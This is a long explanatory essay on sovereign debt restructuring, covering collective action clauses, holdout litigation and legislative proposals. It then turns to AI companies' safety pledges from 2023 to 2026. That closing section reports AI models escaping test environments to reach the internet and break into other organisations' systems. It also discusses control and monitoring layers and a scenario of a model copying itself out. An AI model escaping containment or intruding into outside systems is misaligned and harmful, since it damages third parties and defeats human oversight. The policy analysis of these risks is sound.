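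Real blocking positions may cost less or more than the table suggests. If holders of 15% of the bonds already oppose the offer, the fund needs only a little over 10% more. That would cost about $15 million in a separate vote and $150 million in a single vote. Blocking a smaller series would cost even less. But a fund that tried to buy over $1 billion of bonds would probably push up the price.

A single vote across all of Greece's foreign-law bonds might not have solved its problem, since the 71% that eventually took part would have fallen short of the 75% required. But a fund could no longer have escaped the restructuring by blocking the vote in one small series, so more investors might have accepted.

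The single vote can also hurt a minority of bondholders. If one of the ten series in the example votes unanimously against the offer, the proposal still passes when about 83.4% of the other nine support it. A government could therefore design an offer that favors most holders at the expense of a few. The uniform applicability requirement is meant to prevent this, but identical terms do not guarantee equal losses. In 2012 every Greek bondholder received the same package, yet Zettelmeyer and colleagues calculated losses of 75% or more on bonds due within a year and less than 50% on bonds due after 2025. Holders of the short-term bonds lost more because they gave up full repayment that was due much sooner.

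Gelpern, Heller and Setser (2015) observe in *Count the Limbs* that the markets "yawned" and adopted a clause that took away each series' separate vote, with less resistance than the weaker clauses had met. The Argentine case probably helped, because holders of restructured bonds had just lost their payments to a lawsuit by holdouts and so had a direct interest in stopping such suits.

Official and industry support also came quickly. The IMF (2014) endorsed the new clauses in October, after 18 months of discussions with investors, borrowers and governments. In January 2015 the Institute of International Finance (IIF 2015) encouraged its members to promote them. ICMA's first version was for English-law bonds, and in May 2015 it published one for New York-law bonds (ICMA 2015). Kazakhstan and Mexico had already used enhanced clauses in bonds sold in late 2014. Most new international bonds now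 contain them, and studies have found no general increase in borrowing costs.

### The attempt at a United Nations treaty

Argentina and other developing countries wanted a treaty as well. On 9 September 2014, eleven days after ICMA published its clauses, the UN General Assembly voted to work towards a "multilateral legal framework" for restructuring sovereign debt. Bolivia introduced the resolution on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. It passed by 124 votes to 11, with 41 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia. Most other members of the European Union abstained.

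The American government argued that a statutory mechanism would create uncertainty and that better contracts were the solution. It had a veto at the IMF but not in the General Assembly, so it could not block a vote there. But the Assembly cannot impose a treaty on its members. New York and English law governed nearly all international sovereign bonds, so a treaty without the United States and the United Kingdom would have left holdouts free to sue in New York and English courts.

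A committee of the Assembly met in New York during 2015 to continue the work, but the United States and several other opponents did not attend. The committee produced principles instead of a treaty. On 10 September 2015 the Assembly adopted these *Basic Principles on Sovereign Debt Restructuring Processes* by 136 votes to 6, with 41 abstentions. Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

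The nine principles include good faith, transparency, equal treatment of creditors and respect for a state's immunity from lawsuits. The ninth calls on minority creditors to respect a restructuring that a qualified majority has approved, and encourages governments to use collective action clauses. None of the principles is binding in itself. The treaty's supporters therefore ended up recommending the contract clauses that its opponents preferred, although they also wanted broader legal protections.

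In 2003, a proposed treaty made majority clauses more acceptable. The evidence that the push for a UN treaty did the same for the enhanced clause is much weaker, though the two episodes look similar. Discussions of the enhanced clause had begun in early 2013, more than a year before the first UN vote, and the clause's main supporters had little to fear from a treaty they could refuse to join. Argentina's congress wrote the UN principles into national law in November 2015, and Argentina paid the holdouts five months later.

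## How the clauses have worked and what they leave out, 2016–2026

In its 2025 stocktaking, the IMF found enhanced collective action clauses in 98% of the international sovereign bonds, by value, issued between June 2020 and June 2025. The share of all outstanding international sovereign bonds with these clauses rose from about 50% to 79% over the same five years. Holdouts rarely blocked a bond restructuring in that time. But countries in default now wait longer for relief than they did in the 2010s, partly because their bond contracts don't cover much of their debt.

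The 98% figure excludes euro-area governments, which must use their own clause, and some bonds sold under arrangements that predate October 2014. Some of those bonds probably carry older clauses, so the true share may be a little lower. About half of the outstanding bonds without the enhanced clause mature within ten years, so roughly a tenth of the present stock will still lack it in 2035. Nearly all of these bonds have some kind of majority clause.

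### Argentina and Ecuador test the clauses

The first large tests came in 2020, when Argentina and Ecuador restructured their debt. Argentina asked investors to exchange about $65 billion of foreign-law bonds, some with the two-limb clause from 2005 and others with the enhanced clause. In its first offer, in April, Argentina reserved the right to decide after the vote which series to count together, a practice lawyers call redesignation.

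Suppose a country has ten bond series of $500 million each. Holders of 80% support the offer in eight series, but holders of only 30% support it in the other two. Overall support is 70%, which is enough for the first part of a two-limb vote, but the second part requires half of each series, and those two fall short. If the government can drop them after counting the votes, the offer passes easily in the other eight. Investors objected that a government could keep rearranging the series until it found a combination that won.

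They also feared a second step, which they nicknamed Pac-Man. After exchanging the eight series for new bonds, the government could hold a single vote that counted the new bonds together with the two old series. If the new bonds had a principal of $4 billion, their holders would have 80% of the votes. They could bind the holders of the remaining $1 billion even if all of those holders objected, and they would have little sympathy for investors seeking better terms than they had accepted themselves.

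Argentina improved its offer in August and agreed to limit both tactics in its new bonds. Holders of about 93.5% of its bonds accepted, and the clauses raised the amount exchanged to 99%. Ecuador had agreed to similar limits before Argentina did. Two investment funds sued in New York, alleging that Ecuador's offer punished holders who refused it. The judge declined to stop the vote, and Ecuador won it by a wide margin.

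Investors in the 1990s had worried that a majority could impose a bad deal on them, and the disputes of 2020 revived that worry in a more technical form. Borrowers and investors settled the main dispute within a few months by changing the contract, without any new law.

### Five votes and one holdout

The IMF reviewed eight countries that had since completed most of a restructuring with private creditors. Their restructurings covered about $98 billion of debt: $55 billion in international bonds, $14 billion in foreign commercial loans and $29 billion in domestic debt. The review left out unfinished cases such as Lebanon, Venezuela and Ethiopia, so it doesn't measure how often negotiations stall. Five of the eight countries used majority clauses.

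| | How the votes were counted | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Suriname | Two series, each separately | 92.5% and 97.3% |
| Zambia | Three series, each separately | 92.1% to 96.0% |
| Ghana | Twelve series in a two-limb vote, three separately | 98.7% in the joint vote, 92.4% to 98.7% in the others |
| Ukraine | Fourteen series in a two-limb vote | Over 97.3% overall, at least 95% in each series |
| Sri Lanka | Seven series in a two-limb vote, four separately | Over 96% in the joint vote and 96% to 99% in three others; the fourth failed |

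No country has yet used the single vote across all series, the strongest of the three procedures. Support in Suriname, Zambia and Ukraine was so high that the clause Mexico adopted in 2003 would also have been enough. The newer, enhanced clause may still have helped, because investors who expect to lose a vote have little reason to buy a blocking position or to vote no. But the results are better evidence for majority voting in general than for the enhanced clause in particular.

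Sri Lanka's failed vote concerned a $1 billion bond due in July 2022. Hamilton Reserve Bank, based on the Caribbean island of Nevis, held about $250 million of it, roughly the amount needed to block a 75% vote in that series. The bank stayed out of the negotiations and sued in New York in June 2022.

Sri Lanka asked the court to halt the case while it negotiated with its other creditors. The U.S. government backed the request in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2023). France and the United Kingdom also supported it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Stays Lawsuit Against Sri Lanka to Allow Debt Restructuring to Proceed*. On 1 November 2023 Judge Denise Cote granted a six-month stay, which she extended four times, until 31 January 2025. By then Sri Lanka had exchanged nearly all its other bonds despite the lawsuit, but Hamilton's had not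 been restructured.

The case then turned to who owned the bonds. In April 2025 Cote let Sri Lanka investigate whether Hamilton was the true owner or was acting for someone else. The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, reported that she could dismiss the suit if Hamilton was not the true owner. *HRB claims lack of evidence challenging ISB ownership* (Fernando, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hamilton said the investigation had found nothing against it and that Sri Lanka was trying to delay the case. In March Cote allowed more expert evidence and adopted Sri Lanka's timetable, which *Order issued in favour of SL in HRB dispute* (Fernando, 2026) gives in detail. The last brief was due on 29 July 2026, more than four years after Hamilton sued.

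A creditor who can wait may still do well. Sri Lanka promised holders of its new bonds that it would not give other commercial creditors a better deal later, but the promise excludes final court judgments. If Hamilton wins, Sri Lanka can pay it in full without paying anyone else more.

### Why lenders did not copy the bondholders

In 2021 the British Treasury brought together officials, lenders and lawyers to write a majority voting clause for sovereign loans, which still follow the unanimity rule. Two industry bodies, ICMA and the Loan Market Association, published the clause in November 2022. It would let lenders holding 75% of a loan bind the rest. Three years later, people in the market told the IMF that nobody had adopted it.

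The IMF suggests several explanations. No prominent borrower has gone first, so a country that asked for the clause might have to pay extra for its novelty. Lenders are also reluctant to give up their individual vetoes. New York bonds faced similar obstacles before Mexico acted, and a large borrower might overcome these in the same way. A third obstacle is harder to remove. Countries increasingly borrow from single banks instead of syndicates, and a majority clause has no use in a loan with one lender. Even in a syndicated loan, the clause would apply only to votes within that loan.

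Lenders are also more varied than they were in the 1980s. They include Chinese commercial banks, commodity traders, suppliers and private credit funds, which rarely form a joint committee as bondholders do. A bank may have passed the risk of its loan to an investor whom the borrower cannot identify. Loan terms are usually secret, so each lender worries that another is getting a better deal. By September 2025, Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had completed their main bond exchanges but still had loans to restructure. The sums were fairly small in most of these cases, but Zambia had $3.3 billion of commercial loans to restructure, almost as much as the $3.9 billion of bonds it had exchanged.

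Bondholders have responded with the most favoured creditor clause, which requires the country to pay them more if it later gives certain other creditors a better deal. Suppose holders of $10 billion of bonds accept 60 cents on the dollar, and a bank with a $100 million loan then demands 80 cents. Paying the bank 80 cents would cost the country an extra $20 million, but giving the bondholders the same rate would cost another $2 billion. The country has a strong reason to refuse, so the bank has less to gain by waiting.

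Ghana and Sri Lanka included such clauses in their new bonds. The bank has signed nothing and no majority can bind it, but a contract between other parties has changed what it can expect from holding out. The bank can still refuse to settle, however, and bondholders who enforced the clause might push the country into another default. No dispute has yet tested the recent versions of these clauses.

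Climate clauses, which postpone payments after a hurricane or similar disaster, have spread slowly too. The postponed payments usually earn interest, so the lender should lose little beyond the delay. A British-led group drafted a model clause for bonds in 2022. Several development banks now offer the clause in their loans, and Barbados and the Bahamas included it in commercial loans in 2024. In June 2025 Barbados sold an international bond with the clause, apparently at no extra cost. The IMF considers the prospects for wider use unclear.

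### Collateral and government lenders

Some creditors have little need to hold out because they can take the borrower's property or income. Chad and the Republic of Congo owed money to commodity traders under contracts tied to their natural resources, some of which sped up repayment when oil prices rose. A creditor with this protection has little reason to negotiate, and a government may keep paying it for fear of losing its main export, so other creditors have to accept larger losses. Most sovereign debt remains unsecured, but 80% of the commercial loans that low-income countries took in 2024 had collateral, a guarantee or similar support.

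Government lenders are the largest group outside both the bond clauses and the model loan clause. In low-income countries, bonds made up about 10% of external public debt at the end of 2023, while other governments held 32% and international institutions 48%. In emerging markets other than China, bonds accounted for 53%. The enhanced clause therefore addresses much of the restructuring problem for a country like Argentina, but only a small part of it for a country like Chad.

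The Paris Club, an informal group of mostly rich creditor countries, was for decades the main forum for government lenders. China became one of the largest lenders to poor countries without joining it. In November 2020 the G20, which includes China, agreed with the Paris Club on a Common Framework for restructuring the debts of low-income countries. A country that wants relief applies, and its government creditors form a committee to negotiate with it. The country must then seek relief on comparable terms from its private creditors.

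The Common Framework is a political agreement that cannot bind bondholders or banks. It relies on government creditors to withhold relief if private creditors do not do their share. The IMF adds to the pressure because it usually needs assurances of debt relief before it approves a loan. Chad, Zambia, Ethiopia and Ghana have used the Framework. Sri Lanka and Suriname negotiated outside it but also needed relief from both governments and private creditors.

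### Why restructurings still take years

The IMF's eight cases took an average of 2.5 years from default or the announcement of a restructuring to completion. The average was 1.1 years in the thirteen cases that the IMF reviewed in 2020, and 3.4 years between 1975 and 2010. The increase from 1.1 to 2.5 years is partly because most of the recent countries restructured after defaulting, which generally takes longer, while most of the thirteen acted before default. The pandemic also caused delays.

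Countries also tend to negotiate with one group of creditors at a time, usually governments first, then bondholders, then other commercial lenders, so an early delay holds up everyone else. Zambia defaulted in November 2020 and reached a deal with its bondholders in October 2023, but the committee of government creditors rejected it because the bondholders would have given up too little compared with the governments. Zambia renegotiated and completed the bond exchange in June 2024. More than 92% of the holders in each series approved the new terms, so a better voting rule would have saved very little time.

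Creditors lost an average of 36% in the recent cases, compared with 23% in the cases that the IMF reviewed in 2020. These figures compare the present value of the old and new payments, and higher interest rates after 2022 explain part of the increase. Some of the debt relief can also be reversed. A clause in Ghana's new bonds adds about $4.8 billion to the principal if the country defaults again while the clause applies, slightly more than the $4.6 billion that bondholders gave up. Sri Lanka and Zambia agreed to similar clauses.

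Bondholders had a reason to ask for this clause. Creditor governments tend to grant relief by lowering interest and delaying repayment, without reducing the principal, so bondholders who accept a cut in principal would have a smaller share of the claims in any second restructuring. The clause restores their share. It probably made the first deal easier to reach, but it could make a second one harder.

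### The case for adding a stay

Gregory Makoff spent more than twenty years restructuring the debts of companies and countries. In *The Case for CAC-Based Reforms* (June 2026), he argues that 25 years of work on the clauses have "essentially solved the holdout creditor problem". He thinks a bankruptcy procedure would be slower and more expensive, and cites Puerto Rico's debt restructuring in federal court, which took six years and cost $2.1 billion.

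He also thinks admirers of the SDRM remember Krueger's 2001 speech but forget the weaker 2003 proposal, which required creditors to approve any stay. Similarly, American cities once needed the support of 51% of their creditors to restructure under bankruptcy law. Congress dropped that requirement in the mid-1970s, when it became clear that bondholders would use it to block a filing by New York City.

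The clauses do not provide a stay either, and Makoff wants a US statute that would let judges halt lawsuits for as long as the debtor country negotiates in good faith. Judges already delay some cases, as Cote did for Sri Lanka. But the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which governs lawsuits against foreign states, lets them delay enforcement only for a reasonable period. In 2003 Judge Thomas Griesa granted Argentina several short stays, then stopped because he doubted that the law allowed more. When Argentina tried to complete its exchange in 2005, Elliott and others asked the court to seize some of the old bonds that investors had handed in. They lost, but the dispute delayed the exchange by about three months.

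The proposal is modest, and the Sri Lankan case suggests that it would work. But the case weakens the argument that the proposal is urgently needed, because the judge halted the suit for fifteen months under existing law. A statute would mainly help a country that faced a less willing judge or lacked the American government's support.

Makoff's account of the wider system is more optimistic than the evidence supports. He writes that countries negotiate with governments, domestic creditors and bondholders in parallel, and that each group's relief depends on the others', but the IMF found that recent negotiations mostly took place one after another. He himself lists unsolved problems, including bonds without the enhanced clause, loans without joint voting, and debts that governments hide in state-owned companies.

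Venezuela has all of these problems. It defaulted in 2017 and still had no deal with its creditors when the IMF published its stocktaking in October 2025. Its bonds predate the enhanced clause, and some need 85% or even unanimous approval from bondholders. Its state oil company also owes billions of dollars on bonds whose payment terms cannot change without every holder's consent. A stay would protect Venezuela from new lawsuits during negotiations, but it would not add majority voting to contracts that lack it.

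### The New York bills

Advocates of legislation think the clauses address too narrow a problem. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted in New York Focus' *Amid Global Debt Crisis, Albany Advances Bill to Rein In Hedge Funds* (2025), said countries spend so much on debt payments that they cannot invest in health, education and growth. On this view, a restructuring that 97% of bondholders approve can still come too late and leave the country with too much debt.

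Campaigners have promoted three kinds of bill in New York. The first would create a restructuring procedure under state law. One version, the New York State Senate's *Sovereign debt stability act*, would let a country petition for relief, have its debts verified and put a plan to a vote. It was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Makoff, who opposes such a procedure, calls it "dead as a doornail". The second kind would limit how much private creditors could recover.

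The third, which has come closest to passing, would revive a defense Peru used against Elliott in the 1990s, the rule against buying claims in order to sue (champerty). In 2004 New York exempted purchases of more than $500,000 from the rule. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1477* (2025) would remove the exemption for "litigious holdout investors" in sovereign debt, while protecting investors who normally hold bonds or cooperate in restructurings. It would also lower the interest on unpaid judgments, which New York set at 9% in 1981, to roughly the yield on one-year US government debt. On a $250 million judgment, a yield of 4% would give the creditor $10 million a year instead of $22.5 million, so it would lose less by settling early.

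A champerty bill stalled in the state Assembly in 2024. The Senate passed S1477 in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly. The Senate passed it again on 2 June 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that its sponsors still had no promise of an Assembly vote that week, and Newsday (2026) reported that the legislature adjourned for the year on 5 June.

Financial trade associations argue that the bill would raise borrowing costs, encourage debtors to fight in court and drive business out of New York. SIFMA's *Opposition to S.1477-A (Krueger) / A.643-B (González-Rojas) (Champerty Bill)* (2026) cites a Texas law that bars debtors from using a creditor's intention to sue as a defence. According to the official analysis of that law, it was meant to make Texas "a leader in sovereign debt cases".

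The threat to leave New York law has been credible enough to change contracts. Under Suriname's new bonds, a simple majority of holders can approve a change of governing law. Under Sri Lanka's, holders of 20% of each series can demand a vote on moving from New York to English law. But the IMF has seen no shift away from New York law in new bond sales, and at the time of its report no legislature had adopted any of the recent proposals.

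The IMF warns that such laws may weaken creditors' rights and make borrowing more expensive, and that a law in one jurisdiction may achieve little if lenders can choose another. The United Kingdom, Belgium and France already have laws that limit some creditors' claims, but nobody has invoked them. This could mean that the laws are unnecessary, or that they deter lawsuits. The IMF does not rule out legislation for a narrow purpose or in a widespread debt crisis.

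### The United Nations after Seville

Before the UN conference on financing for development in Seville in mid-2025, many campaigners were still calling for a treaty, in the form of a UN convention on sovereign debt. The United States withdrew from the negotiations, and the remaining governments agreed only to begin UN talks that would recommend ways to close gaps in the system for dealing with sovereign debt. The conference also launched an alliance to promote clauses that pause debt payments after a shock. Its most concrete proposal on restructuring was therefore once again a contract term.

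A UN convention could in theory cover the loans and debts owed to governments that bond clauses leave out. It would need the consent of the governments that now cause much of the delay, including China as a lender and the United States and the United Kingdom as the homes of the main courts. A New York statute would not need their consent, but it would cover only debts under New York law. It could have bound Hamilton, for example, but it could not have sped up decisions by Zambia's government creditors.

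## AI safety pledges and how far they were kept, 2023–2026

Governments first asked AI companies to promise to take precautions, much as finance ministries had done with bond clauses in the 1990s. Since July 2023, leading developers have signed parts of five major sets of commitments, of which only the European code of 2025 is backed by law.

| Pledge | Who signed | Notable absences | What a breach costs |
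|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | xAI and the Chinese developers | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Criticism |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies; xAI accepted one chapter of three | Meta and the large Chinese developers | Fines, if the company also breaks the law behind the code |
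| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft and Amazon | Criticism |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Criticism |

A company that breaks a pledge may also face a claim that it misled customers or investors.

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to test new models before release, with outside help, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The other five promises were to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each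 model's limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and other models already on the market. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Some promises were so vague that a company could hardly break them. For example, any company with a research department can claim to prioritize research on risks.

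In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

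A company that scored zero in this study may still have had good security without disclosing it, and secrecy can be sensible because details could help thieves. But a promise puts little pressure on a company if outsiders cannot check whether it was kept.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The signers included xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, so this pledge covered a wider range of companies than the American one. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join, although both signed a separate Chinese set of commitments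 in December 2024.

Each company would choose its own thresholds, so it could also choose to set none. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the pause was the most important part of their pledge.

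In 2025, neither Elon Musk's company xAI nor Google was penalised when its compliance with safety pledges was late or disputed. xAI published only a draft safety framework in February, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published that version in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

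The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might threaten human survival. These grades are expert opinions about safety in general, so Wang's scores are better evidence of whether companies kept their pledges.

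All these scores describe companies before the incidents of 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. The 2023 pledges relied on testing as the safeguard, but these break-ins came from the tests themselves, so a company could have caused all of them while keeping its promise to test before release.

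### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A developer that signs it agrees to assess severe risks before release, normally with independent evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within deadlines as short as two days.

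OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the other two as harmful to innovation.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Following the code is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $200 billion could therefore be fined up to $6 billion. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

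Meta's refusal therefore had a different effect from refusing the Seoul or Washington pledges. Meta gave up a convenient way to comply, but its duties under the Act stayed the same. The arrangement resembles the euro area's treaty on majority clauses, where a binding rule backed a standard text drafted by specialists. The EU's arrangement works only because Meta wants to sell in Europe, so a developer with no European business could ignore both the code and the Act.

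### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies show how little they trust one another to hold back. In a note added to its policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

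OpenAI adopted a similar term in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made some of the company's protections depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its strictest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall outside that category if a rival's product already offered the same help.

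In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in earlier versions of its policy to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It promised regular public risk reports instead. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

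The argument is a fair description of the free rider problem, but making a pledge conditional on what rivals do does not always create a loophole. In the earlier example of five developers, each gains 2 if all take the precaution, and one that skips it alone gains 4. Suppose all five promise to take it only as long as everyone else does. A developer that skips it then ends up with 0, because the others stop too. Compared with keeping the promise, cheating loses it 2 instead of gaining it 2, at least if the others notice quickly.

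The same condition does harm when one developer was never going to cooperate. If the fifth refuses from the start, the other four could each still gain 1 by continuing, but under the condition they give up and all end at 0. The real terms are also too vague to deter anyone. They let a company lower its safeguards without specifying when or by how much, and a reckless rival has no reason to fear that.

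### A registry of plans for when prevention fails

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that Anthropic's term is transparent and conditional, as a good coordination rule should be, but that it only relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the harm. Mengesha's broader criticism is that company policies focus on preventing accidents and contain almost nothing about how several companies and governments would act together after one.

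Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself any further. Its developer may have an internal rule for this, but the cloud provider hosting the copy, the other developers and the government do not know the rule or what the developer expects of them. They would have to work it out during the emergency. Preparation also has a free rider problem, so Mengesha expects companies to do too little of it.

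The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every emergency on it, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Sensitive plans would stay confidential. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and some might post a bond they would forfeit if they failed to act.

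Mengesha supports the registry with experiments on climate cooperation, in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when people do not know how much is enough, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. The experiments are weaker support for the registry than they appear, because they varied what people knew about the threshold. A registry would tell companies about one another's plans, but nobody knows where the threshold for dangerous AI lies.

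The registry suits problems in which each party would act if it knew what the others would do, such as an emergency that threatens all of them. It would do less to make a company accept a costly delay that it prefers to avoid whatever its rivals do. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, but replies that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice, and that a few willing participants are enough to start. That seems right for emergency planning, where two companies that have exchanged plans are better off even if a third has not.

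### The calls for a slowdown

In early September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could destroy humanity. Within days the heads of several competing companies agreed that development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among them.

In a long essay, Amodei had proposed a plan that began with giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier developers. They would have offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits to the pace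 of progress. He outlined several levels of agreement with rival states.

The companies immediately promised desks and laptops for evaluators, but left a slower pace of development to negotiation. Hosting evaluators costs a company little and may improve its reputation, though it puts some of its secrets at risk. Slowing down could drive away customers and investors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict output. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety, which is true of what it can do alone.

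*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed it in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The authority's power comes from a law that makes most brokers join, so an AI version without such a law would lack that power.

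The White House did not share the alarm. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was dismissive even though OpenAI and xAI had backed Amodei's proposal.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House. The document they signed there is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

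1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

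The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

This document is better than the 2023 text because it covers training as well as release and assigns duties to particular people inside the company. But none of its four layers includes a point at which a company must stop, which the Seoul commitments had required, at least in principle. It also does nothing to slow the race between companies, although three of the signing companies' leaders had just called for a slowdown. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the document as making every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely".

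Nvidia was the most interesting signer because most developers depend on its chips and it could limit their access. It accepted the same four layers as the other signers, with no condition on who may buy its chips.

*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's own leaders. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same executives might also ignore warnings from a second team.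 A committee of independent directors could help if it is willing to overrule the executives.

Also on 29 September, one US senator blocked quick passage of a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The Senate can skip its usual debate and vote only if nobody objects. After an objection, supporters can still pass the bill, but they must find time on the Senate's schedule and usually need 60 of 100 votes. The companies left Washington that day having promised to arrange audits, but the law did not require them to do so.

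### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* lists the Call's main promises as outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

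Shared alerts are a useful addition, because developers can learn from another company's accident about a fault in their own models. But the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when to test. The code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed in 2025 already set deadlines for reporting incidents in Europe, so the Call added little to their duties there. Google and Meta had signed in Washington six weeks earlier but did not sign in Paris, while Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington.

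### What pledges can do before there is a law

One argument for pledges is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it took more than three years to enter into force, and the drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Joint Commitment came about two weeks after the calls for a slowdown. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open.

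Pledges also let companies try out rules before a legislature makes them binding, and this has already produced law. Several developers had been publishing safety frameworks for a year or more when California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators did not have to invent the framework, and companies could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The News International reports that in September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards.

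California's penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a developer can now be taken to court for ignoring its own published framework. It may still weaken that framework openly.

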